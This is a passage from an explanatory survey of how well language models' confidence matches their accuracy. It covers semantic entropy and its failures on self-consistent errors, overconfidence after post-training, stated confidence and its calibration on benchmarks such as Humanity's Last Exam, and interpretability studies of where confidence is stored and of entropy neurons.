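In the first section's example, where confidence is 70% and accuracy is 60%, the best choice is $e^t = 0.643$. This lowers the confidence to 60% and reduces the loss by 0.023 nats per question.

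The theorem lets $t$ vary with the confidence level. It states that a model is perfectly $B$-calibrated if and only if no reweighting of this kind lowers its log loss. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which a small calibration error corresponds to a small possible reduction in that loss.

The theorem holds for every $B$, including rules that sort answers in ways no model could track, so it can't by itself explain why calibration should appear for meanings. Whether calibration appears there depends on which reweightings a model can learn.

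### Knowing the answer distribution before writing

A language model can't multiply the probabilities of whole answers directly. It has to get the same effect by changing its next-token probabilities. Let $g$ be the probability that an answer will end up in the top class, given the text so far including a candidate token. The model must multiply that token's probability by

$$1 - g + g\,e^t$$

and then rescale. Suppose $e^t = 0.643$ and the top class is "Canberra":

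| Candidate first token | $g$ | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 1 | 0.643 |
| The | 0.7 | 0.750 |
| Sydney | 0 | 1 |

"The" gets an intermediate factor because it can begin answers of either kind. The model needs $g$ at every step to apply the right factors. It also needs its overall semantic confidence before the first token, because the size of the correction depends on that confidence.

This leads to the main prediction that a base model should be semantically calibrated when it can easily predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, even if it doesn't know which answer is correct. This seems easy for "What is the capital of France?", but if a mathematics problem takes ten lines of working, the model may be unable to predict its final answer without working through those steps.

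Only part of the argument has a proof:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Calibration is equivalent to no reweighting lowering the loss | Proved |
| A small added circuit can apply the reweighting, given the values of $g$ | Proved |
| If a model can easily predict its own answer distribution, it can also easily learn the reweighting | Conjectured |
| Pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unused | Assumed, with a proof of a similar but weaker result |

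The argument also requires the test questions to resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, whose questions target popular misconceptions. But Anthropic's largest base models were well calibrated on a version with lettered answer choices, so this exception may depend on the format.

The same reasoning may explain why image classifiers are often overconfident even though they are also trained on log loss. Their developers care about the number of errors and often keep training after the loss on unseen images has started to rise, whereas developers of language models stop before the loss on unseen text rises.

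### More than 650 tests

To test the predictions, Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used four sets of questions: TriviaQA, SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for OpenAI's models), GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics). Each prompt contained five worked examples showing the model whether to answer in a few words, in a full sentence or, for mathematics, with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers sampled 50 responses to each question, using up to 10,000 questions per set, and measured a smoothed version of ECE.

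Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a few words or a sentence, on SimpleQA, easier trivia and both sets of mathematics problems. A full sentence can be worded in many more ways than a short phrase, so the similar results for the two styles support the idea that the models are calibrated over meanings rather than specific wordings.

Model size made little difference to calibration. Even base models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated, and more accurate models had no lower calibration error. This differs from the multiple-choice results, where larger base models had better calibrated letter probabilities. A small model that is right only 10% of the time can still be calibrated if its sampled answers differ enough in meaning.

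To test the proposed cause, the researchers also trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to an otherwise fixed network, for each of five sizes of Qwen2.5 base model. The adapter had to produce the model's usual distribution of final answers immediately after reading a GSM8K question. Its log loss can't fall below the semantic entropy of the original model's answers, so the gap between the two shows how hard the distribution is to predict.

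With three answer styles per model, this gave 15 cases. The model's calibration error was low where the adapter came close to the minimum and high elsewhere. Most of the badly predicted cases involved step-by-step reasoning, so the correlation largely reflects the difference between reasoning and direct answers. The 0.5-billion-parameter model answering in sentences is more informative, because its answers were hard to predict and its calibration was poor even though it did no explicit reasoning.

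The adapter test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so in principle someone could use it to judge whether to trust semantic confidence on questions that nobody has marked. But 15 cases from one model family on one set of questions are too few to rely on.

### What post-training changes

The theory predicts calibration only for models trained with log loss. It doesn't imply that other models must be miscalibrated, but many of the post-trained models in these tests were, usually through overconfidence. Rewarding correct answers is one reason to expect overconfidence. If a model's best guess has a 60% chance of being right, the model gets the most reward by giving that guess every time, which raises its semantic confidence to 100%.

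The Mistral comparison in the first section fits the theory, though it covers only one family of models. The only badly miscalibrated version had been trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers instead of log loss on text.

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found a similar shift among wrong answers alone. About 20% of the errors from the base version of a Mistral model had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of those from the instruction-tuned version had a probability of at least 0.9.

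Post-training doesn't harm calibration on every task and measure. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions on sorting user requests into categories. Tuning worsened calibration in five pairs and improved it in three, including Qwen2.5-7B, whose ECE fell from 0.173 to 0.066. The confidence measure was an approximation for free text, not the share of samples with the same meaning, so these results don't directly contradict Nakkiran and colleagues.

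A different reward might also avoid the problem. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) uses a reward that combines each sampled answer's correctness and its agreement with the other samples. Training on this reward changes the distribution of answers itself, so the user can still estimate confidence from the samples.

### Why reasoning can make a model underconfident

Base models were poorly calibrated on both sets of mathematics problems when they reasoned step by step. They were underconfident, which seems odd because they were well calibrated when they answered immediately.

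The explanation is that a vote among samples can be right more often than a single sample. Suppose a model works through a problem 50 times and reaches the correct answer, 18, in 30 runs. In the other 20, arithmetic slips produce eight different wrong answers. The semantic confidence is 0.60, and the most common answer is right. If most problems go this way, the most common answer is right almost 100% of the time at a confidence of about 60%. Nakkiran and colleagues observed this pattern on GSM8K.

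Raising the probability of the top answer would lower the log loss, but the model would have to predict, at the start of its reasoning, which answer most of its attempts will reach. A model that reasons step by step can't do this.

Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct problems, so any correction would have to depend on how hard the questions are.

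Reasoning has the opposite effect on the probability of an answer letter at the end of a single run. As the previous section explained, it often pushes that probability close to 1.

### When newer models repeat themselves

Even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on one in twenty of the answers it gives with 95% confidence. Sampling methods work poorly when a model's samples nearly always agree, whether or not they are right. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on four models, including GPT-5.4. When the models gave wrong answers, all the samples formed a single group, making semantic entropy zero, in 39% of cases on one set of questions and 99% on another.

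The table gives AUROC for three of the methods on GPT-5.4 and leaves out a set with only 30 questions. The graded method uses the degree of similarity between samples instead of sorting them into groups, and the token method combines token probabilities from all the samples.

| Questions | Semantic entropy | Graded similarity | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 |
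| Ambiguous questions (AmbigQA) | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 |
| Multi-step questions (HotpotQA) | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 |

Semantic entropy is at chance on four of the six sets, far below the 0.790 average from 2024. Some of this is due to the grouping rather than the model. Instead of testing for entailment, Pawar and colleagues converted each answer into a vector and grouped answers whose vectors were similar enough. This can merge answers that differ only in a number or a name. On the summaries and the cheques, the graded method did much better using the same similarity figures, so the samples must have differed in ways that the grouping hid. On the finance and reading questions, the graded method was also close to chance, so real agreement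 between the samples is a more likely explanation.

The confidence intervals of the leading methods overlap, so the table doesn't show which is best. *BEACON* (2026) measured a similarly weak AUROC of 0.595 for semantic entropy on its own benchmark, this time with entailment-based grouping. Combining semantic entropy with 30 other features raised the AUROC to 0.825 in the best run.

Semantic entropy still works well in some settings. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) measured AUROCs from 0.752 to 0.884 on TriviaQA for four post-trained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. But for one of them, Qwen3 4B, many right and wrong answers had an entropy of almost exactly zero, so no threshold could separate them. This matters most when a user can accept few errors. When the researchers tested another of the models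 on biomedical questions, they set the threshold for a strict target error rate, but the actual rate on new questions stayed well above it.

### Errors in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these repeated errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called a model's most likely answer a self-consistent error if it was wrong and 15 random samples all had the same meaning. In Qwen and Llama models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, other errors became much rarer as model size increased, but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more frequent, so they made up a growing share of all errors.

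They then tested how well several scores separated each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROC across four models and two question sets.

| Score | Errors that varied between samples | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

The drop for semantic entropy follows almost directly from its definition. An error that appears in every sample has zero entropy, so it looks at least as trustworthy as any correct answer. The other two rows are more informative because those scores don't fail by definition. P(True) remained somewhat useful, but a model that repeats an error also tends to label it true when prompted to check it.

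Such errors need not come from missing knowledge. Simhi and colleagues selected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, then asked them again with different instructions. When the instructions sounded natural, such as a request for clear and accurate answers, 4% to 11% of the answers became wrong, depending on the model and the set of questions. The figure reached 14% with a prompt that contained deliberate typos and suggested that barely passing was good enough. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B changed Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful.

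To count confident errors, Simhi and colleagues chose the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors exceeded that threshold, depending on the model, questions and measure of certainty. With semantic entropy as the measure, the figures for Mistral-7B were 11% on TriviaQA and 20% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. For its instruction-tuned version, they were 23% and 31%. An earlier paper, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), found a similar range of 10% to 40%.

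These confident errors recur across prompts more often than chance would predict, so they are not just noise around the threshold. On Natural Questions, with semantic entropy as the measure, the sets of confident errors under two different prompts overlapped by 13% to 27% (shared errors as a fraction of all errors in either set), compared with 4% to 10% for randomly chosen errors. With token probability, the overlap was 26% to 41%, compared with 5% to 14%. Still, many confident errors under one prompt were not confident errors under another, so rewording the question should expose some that resampling can't.

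Another option is to compare a model's answers with those of a different model, as in the MIT method described earlier. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This is encouraging, but it is a result for only one pair of models, from different developers.

### Grouping mistakes

The grouping can also overstate uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The full date implies the year, but the year doesn't imply the full date, so the answers failed the two-way test and went into separate groups. With two full dates and one bare year, the entropy would be 0.92 bits, even though the samples don't contradict each other.

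Small error rates add up over many comparisons. Kuhn and colleagues checked their entailment model by hand and found it was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA. Sorting the ten Canberra answers takes nine comparisons if "Sydney" comes last. If the mistakes were independent, the model would have about a 51% chance of getting all nine right. Farquhar and colleagues later switched to GPT-3.5 for the comparisons because it agreed well with human raters.

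How precise an answer needs to be depends on its use, so an entailment model can't determine it. A historian may need the exact day of an event when the year would be enough for a quiz. Anyone using these methods should decide how much precision they need in advance and read through some of the groups, particularly for questions about dates, numbers and names.

### The number of samples

Generating the answers takes the most compute. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) classifies detection methods by what they need. Perplexity needs a single pass through the model, while semantic entropy needs one for each sample, plus an entailment model. Comparing the answers usually takes much less compute than generating them, since ten answers make at most 45 pairs and the entailment model can be far smaller than the model that writes the answers. If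 that model reasons at length, every sample requires a full chain of reasoning.

Fewer samples give a rougher estimate. If the true share of an answer is 0.70, the standard error is 0.14 with ten samples and 0.06 with fifty. Ten samples can also miss alternatives. A model that gives its top answer 90% of the time will give it in all ten samples 35% of the time, so a semantic entropy of zero is weak evidence of certainty.

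Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 samples were often enough to rank answers. Estimating a calibrated probability takes more, so Nakkiran and colleagues used 50, which they acknowledge limits practical use. Predicting semantic entropy from the model's activations avoids the repeated sampling, and a later section covers this method.

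## Asking the model to state its confidence

The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one along with its answer. This takes only one response and works with services that don't return token probabilities. Its reliability depends on the model and the task. Some leading models from 2026 are close to calibrated on some tasks, while small open models often write a number near 100% whatever the question. Experiments on open models suggest that the number comes from a signal stored just after the answer, and that this signal is a better predictor of whether the model will keep its answer than of whether the answer is right.

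A stated "80%" is text, and the model assigns a probability to its tokens. As with "I don't know", training on text alone does little to make the stated figures match the model's accuracy.

### Ways of asking

*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to write its confidence beside its answers to elementary mathematics problems. GPT-3's mathematical abilities differ greatly from people's, so it could not succeed just by imitating human expressions of doubt. Its stated confidence was reasonably calibrated, even on types of problem it had not trained on, and did not simply repeat the information in its logits.

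*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models tuned on human feedback could state their confidence without special training. The table gives ChatGPT's ECE with different prompts on trivia, science exam questions (SciQ) and questions about popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

| Source of the confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
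| Number, one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Number, two guesses | 0.050 | 0.132 | 0.361 |
| Number, four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| Number in a second turn, one guess | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Reasoning and answer, then number in a second turn | 0.110 | 0.323 | 0.419 |
| Phrase, converted using a survey of people | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |
| Phrase, converted using its past accuracy | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 |

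In this paper, asking the model to state its confidence reduced calibration error by 55% to 75% when it gave four guesses. With one guess, the error halved only on TriviaQA and fell by 9% and 14% on the other two datasets. People often cite the paper for the finding that stated confidence halves the calibration error of the model's own probabilities, but the baseline was semantic confidence estimated from ten samples, not token probability. A post-trained model that gives the same answer ten times has 100% confidence by that measure, but it can still state a confidence of 70%.

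Asking for several guesses makes the model name alternatives, which also reduces overconfidence in people. For ChatGPT, this mostly lowered its stated confidence without improving how it ranked answers. With four guesses instead of one, a measure of how well confidence selects right answers rose by only about 0.02 on TriviaQA and SciQ, and fell from 0.545 to 0.455 on TruthfulQA.

Asking for the confidence number in a separate turn increased the error on all three sets when the model made one guess. Reasoning before the answer undid only a little of that increase. The method in the last row looks best on SciQ and TruthfulQA, but it used questions with known answers to assign a probability to each phrase, an advantage that most of the other methods lacked.

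A model could also state its confidence before answering, but it would then have to predict whether its answer will be right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, trained probes on the activations of Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. At the end of the question, a probe predicted whether the answer would be right barely better than chance (AUROC 0.53). Just after the answer, the AUROC was 0.66. This favours asking afterwards, although a simple probe may miss information that the model itself could use.

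### Words or numbers

Phrases such as "probably" avoid false precision, but readers disagree about what they mean. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a hedged sentence as a distribution over the probabilities that readers would take from it. Two phrases may both suggest 70% on average, even if readers agree closely about one and hardly at all about the other. The paper's system estimates how confident a response sounds, corrects that estimate using questions with known answers, and rewrites the response with hedges that match the corrected estimate. This reduced calibration error by up to 58% on questions like those used for the correction. However, the system's estimates of what each hedge conveys came from language models acting as readers, and people may interpret the hedges differently.

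When Tian and colleagues used the survey to interpret ChatGPT's phrases, its numbers did about as well as the phrases, except with the one-guess prompts on SciQ and TruthfulQA. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) found that words did much better. In scenarios where the model should have been uncertain, it expressed certainty 14% of the time in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it had to choose a number on a scale where 5 meant certain. The better format evidently depends on the model and the prompt.

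### Small models that are nearly always sure

Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven post-trained models 524 trivia questions and told them to state their confidence as a percentage after each answer. On average, 91.7% of the confidence ratings were 95% or higher, although most of the models got only 59% to 76% of the questions right. Two models never gave a rating below 50%.

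The few lower figures carried some information, with AUROCs between 0.527 and 0.683. But recalibrating a figure this constant would make it calibrated while leaving it useless for choosing which answers to check.

Cacioli also tried a scale of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and accuracy fell below 5% in five of the seven models. He asked the models to rate "the answer above" without first asking for an answer, so the prompt may have caused the low accuracy rather than the phrases.

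The study used one basic numeric prompt on trivia questions and chose the most likely token at every step, so small models may still be able to express doubt under better conditions. Larger models can also behave differently. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B used both ends of a scale of confidence phrases on trivia, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

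### Distilling ten samples into one number

Sampling a model repeatedly can reveal doubt that its stated confidence doesn't reflect, but each sample requires another run. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to train Gemma 3 4B to give the same information in one response. The model first answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. The training target for its stated confidence rose with the number of correct answers, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

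Cacioli registered the plan in advance, including a rule to train only on questions where the model's most common answer was correct. This left 1,107 questions, nearly all with high confidence targets, so the model had almost no examples of when to express doubt. AUROC on new questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, which was a negative result under the registered rules.

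In an exploratory second attempt that restored the other 893 questions, AUROC rose to 0.774, above the 0.701 from the entropy of the first answer token. A control version with shuffled targets stayed at chance, so the gain didn't come just from practising the format. The model stated 5% confidence for 494 of 1,000 answers, of which 22.3% were right, and 95% confidence for 498, of which 77.1% were right. The stated confidence is therefore useful as a two-way flag but not as a graded probability. Accuracy was still 7.5 percentage points lower than before training.

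Despite the title, the targets measure how many samples were correct, not how many agreed. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, Cacioli's target is 5%, even though full agreement suggests high confidence. The method therefore needs questions with known answers. Other kinds of training, discussed in a later section, can also help. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training reduced the gap between Llama-3-8B's average confidence and accuracy from 0.523 to 0.045.

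### Frontier models on very hard questions

The best-known public figures come from Scale Labs' leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. It reports root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gaps between stated confidence and accuracy before averaging them, giving large gaps more weight than ECE does. At launch, the models had errors above 80 points and accuracy below 10%. In the latest table, the most accurate model gets 54.8% right with an error of 39 points, and the second most accurate gets 46.5% right with an error of 20 points.

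The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists models from the February 2026 leaderboard. The last column below, calculated from each model's accuracy, shows the error the model would have if it always stated 100% confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 66 |
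| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 | 94 |

Gemini's error is much lower than Llama's, mostly because Gemini gets more questions right. Both have around 90% of the error that constant certainty would produce. So does the current leader, which has an error of 39 when constant certainty would give it 45. The model with an error of 20 is an exception, since constant certainty would give it 54.

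These figures probably exaggerate how overconfident models are in everyday use. The organisers accepted only questions that several frontier models had failed to answer correctly. Even a perfectly calibrated model would look overconfident on questions chosen because it got them wrong, although this matters less for newer models that weren't used to select the questions. Some answers in the key may also be wrong. According to the Wikipedia article, an investigation by FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect.

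### Frontier models on other tasks

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 frontier models 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some were about spatial reasoning or precise calculation. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts the model could hardly know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Random guessing at a stated 25% would score 0.1875, and five models did worse than that. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367.

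One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, got a Brier score of 0.105, nearly the same as the best models. However, the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. The volunteer got 70.5% right and would have scored 0.208 with the same strategy. The volunteer's stated confidence therefore separated right answers from wrong ones better than Gemini's did.

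GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but did not improve further at high effort, where it was 0.121.

How closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy can depend more on the task than on the model. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which tested AI agents on question answering, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but got about 82% right. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), its average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, though overconfidence on some portraits may have cancelled out underconfidence on others. Most of the slightly older models in the portrait test were overconfident, by up to 29 points.

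*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) measured median expected calibration errors of 0.066 for Claude Opus 5, 0.073 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.075 for Claude Sonnet 5. The other 16 language models it tested all had errors above 0.157. The two GPT-6 models in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) were clearly overconfident. Among the specialised classification models in that paper, the dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the model only 15%. A good result on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model's stated confidence is calibrated elsewhere.

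### Where the number comes from

A model asked for its confidence could compute it at that point from the question and answer, or it could evaluate the answer while writing it, store the result, and retrieve it later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues tested these two explanations on Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt contained a question, the model's own short answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence, and a final colon, after which the model wrote its rating.

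Attention reads only earlier positions, so the activations at the line break cannot depend on the request for a rating that follows. If those activations affect the rating, the model must have stored something relevant to confidence before the request.

Kumaran and colleagues first steered the model by shifting its activations along a direction that separates high-confidence from low-confidence answers. Adding this direction at the line break raised the confidence rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating. The effect peaked in layers 21–25 at the line break and in layers 30–35 at the colon, consistent with information moving from the line break to the colon. Steering the position just after the line break had no effect.

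In the patching experiment, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with average activations, which reduced confidence to the lowest class. They then restored the original activation at one position in one layer. Restoring the line break recovered part of the rating, most at layer 25. Restoring the colon in late layers recovered nearly all of it, but this is less informative because the model computes its output directly from that position.

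Noising tests whether the model needs the activation at a given position to produce its confidence rating. Replacing the activation at the line break with an average over high- and low-confidence examples only partly disrupted the ratings, so the model has other copies of the confidence information or other routes for it to reach the output.

The activation at the line break might still have represented the content of the answer and affected confidence only indirectly. To check this, the researchers transplanted the activation from one question to another. Moving it from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one lowered the confidence rating, and moving it the other way raised the rating. Both changes were larger than the disruption caused by swaps between questions with similar confidence. This is the best evidence that the line break stores confidence itself.

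They also blocked attention between positions. Preventing the colon from attending to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control block did. This is evidence against the idea that the model computes its confidence at the colon. Preventing the colon from attending to the line break also had no effect at first, perhaps because the information could travel through the more than a hundred tokens of instructions in between. With a much shorter prompt, the same block changed about 21% of ratings.

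The experiments show that the model stores information about confidence before the request and that this information affects the rating. Kumaran and colleagues also consider storage the main mechanism, but this is less certain. Even with the short prompt, about four in five ratings stayed the same despite the blocking, though each block covered only 12 layers, so some information may have passed through other layers. Similar results on Qwen 2.5 7B and on other question sets make it less likely that the mechanism is specific to Gemma. In Magistral, a reasoning model, noising the line break had no clear effect, apparently because the reasoning text held the same information.

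### Confidence as commitment

The stored information includes more than a summary of token probabilities. Activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while six measures based on log-probabilities together explained 10%. Kumaran and colleagues interpret the difference as evidence of a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Even with this extra information, stated confidence predicted correctness less well than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

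Kumaran's later paper suggests that stated confidence partly reflects a model's commitment to its answer. Models answered a question and rated their confidence. They then saw the answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Across eight models, the ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted correctness, by 0.16 in AUROC on average. Token probabilities predicted the choice and correctness about equally well.

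Some of that difference could arise even if the rating were only a noisy estimate of correctness. If a model abstains whenever its rating is below 60%, the rating predicts its choices perfectly, even if it predicts correctness poorly. Kumaran tested this explanation on the four models that answered without reasoning by removing the part of the rating that token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted whether the model abstained (median AUROC 0.64) but not whether its answer was correct (0.49). The test assumes that token probabilities capture most of the evidence about correctness. This is reasonable for these models but less so for reasoning models, whose stated confidence often predicted correctness better than token probabilities did.

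Activations in Gemma 4 31B supported the same conclusion. Just after the answer, a probe predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.66 for correctness. Steering towards low stated confidence made the model abstain more often. Steering the other way had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model abstained only about 15% of the time without steering. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) likewise found that a model represents its actual accuracy and its stated confidence in nearly perpendicular directions, so either can change with little effect on the other.

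Stated confidence can still be calibrated. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured expected calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence. Using a separate set of questions to correct the stated confidence lowered these errors to between 0.005 and 0.032, but did not make it better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Components that inflate the number

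Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a network that push stated confidence too high. They studied post-trained Qwen and Llama models with 3 billion parameters. The models answered a question and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers measured how strongly a model leaned toward high confidence by taking the average logit of high ratings (such as 70 and 90) and subtracting that of low ratings (such as 10 and 30).

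Researchers collected wrong answers that the model had given confidently and replaced each with the correct one, which often sharply reduced the model's confidence. They used those cases to trace which attention heads and feed-forward networks accounted for the difference in confidence. Most of the important components were in the middle and late layers. For Qwen, at least eight of the top ten components on one question set were also in the top ten on each of the other two.

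In Qwen, 3,000 of about 528,000 possible connections between components were enough to reproduce most of the effect. Removing the selected connections lowered the score by 74% to 79% across the two models and two question sets.

A further test on Qwen replaced the model's wrong answers with four kinds of alternative. One such wrong answer was "architect", which Qwen gave when asked for the occupation of Henry Feilden, a politician. The last column gives the average change in the confidence score over many such questions.

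| Replacement | Example | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Correct answer, other wording | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

All four replacements reduced the score by a similar amount, mostly through the same components. These components seem to favour the model's original answer over the correct one. That fits Kumaran's results on commitment, but Zhao and colleagues had selected cases in which the correct answer lowered confidence. In cases where the correct answer raised confidence, the top ten components were completely different. The results therefore identify one source of overconfidence, but they don't show that stated confidence is always unrelated to whether the answer is correct.

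They then reduced the activity of the top ten components along the overconfident direction. The table gives the ECE before steering and at the best steering strength.

| Model | PopQA | NQOpen | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.492 → 0.111 | 0.551 → 0.103 | 0.281 → 0.188 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.570 → 0.020 | 0.507 → 0.088 | 0.171 → 0.074 |

The gains were much larger on PopQA and NQOpen, which ask for short factual answers, than on multiple-choice MMLU. Stronger steering eventually made calibration worse in most cases. The strength with the lowest ECE also didn't always give the most useful confidence. On PopQA, Llama's Brier score was best (0.146) at a milder strength, where the ECE was 0.063. At the strength that gave an ECE of 0.020, the Brier score had risen to 0.161.

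A similar intervention worked on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but there is no evidence yet that the same components exist in frontier models. Platt scaling is a simpler method for someone who just needs better confidence figures. It uses questions with known answers to fit a curve from stated confidence to accuracy, and it gave a lower ECE than steering in all four comparisons that Zhao and colleagues report.

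## Reading uncertainty from inside the network

Someone who runs an open model can also look at its activations, which may hold information missing from the output, such as the confidence stored just after an answer. Some neurons control how sharp the output distribution is. Other signals predict whether the model will answer correctly, sometimes before it generates any text and with almost no extra computation. But much of this predictive power comes from how hard a question is or how familiar its subject is, so these signals tend to miss errors about familiar subjects.

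### Neurons that flatten the output

Before multiplying the final hidden vector $h$ by the output matrix $W_u$, the model normalises $h$ by dividing it by a measure of its size, a step the first section left out. (GPT-2's version, LayerNorm, first subtracts the average entry.) Making one part of $h$ larger therefore makes every other part smaller after normalisation.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied entropy neurons, which use this step to lower a model's confidence. Each neuron in the last layer adds its own fixed vector to $h$, multiplied by how active the neuron is. Most of these vectors raise the logits of some tokens relative to others. Entropy neurons have unusually large vectors that barely change any logit directly. This is odd because training penalises large weights, so those with no effect should shrink.

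In GPT-2 Small, $h$ has 768 entries, and the output matrix $W_u$ maps about a dozen directions in that space to nearly zero. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into those directions. This makes $h$ longer without favouring any token, and the normalisation then shrinks all the logits.

Suppose $h$ has only two entries and normalisation divides it by its length. The output matrix ignores the second entry and multiplies the first by 2 for Canberra, 1 for Sydney and 0 for Melbourne. An entropy neuron adds 4 to the second entry:

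| | Neuron off | Neuron on |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden vector | (3, 0) | (3, 4) |
| Length | 3 | 5 |
| Normalised vector | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Logits | 2, 1, 0 | 1.2, 0.6, 0 |
| Canberra | 0.665 | 0.541 |
| Sydney | 0.245 | 0.297 |
| Melbourne | 0.090 | 0.163 |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.20 | 1.43 |

The ranking stays the same, but the entropy rises. Raising the temperature from 1 to 5/3 would have the same effect. However, a user normally sets one temperature for a whole text, while the network can adjust an entropy neuron at every token.

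The neuron hedges against wrong predictions. It raises the log loss from 0.41 to 0.62 if "Canberra" comes next, but lowers it from 2.41 to 1.82 if "Melbourne" does. One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small shows this pattern, slightly increasing the loss on tokens the model predicts correctly and preventing spikes when the model is confidently wrong.

To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed a neuron's activation at its average and measured how much the loss changed, once with the normalisation free to respond and once with its divisor held constant. Holding the divisor constant made little difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons but removed a large part of the effect for six entropy neurons. Normalisation accounted for about 80% of the effect in GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 40% in Pythia and Gemma.

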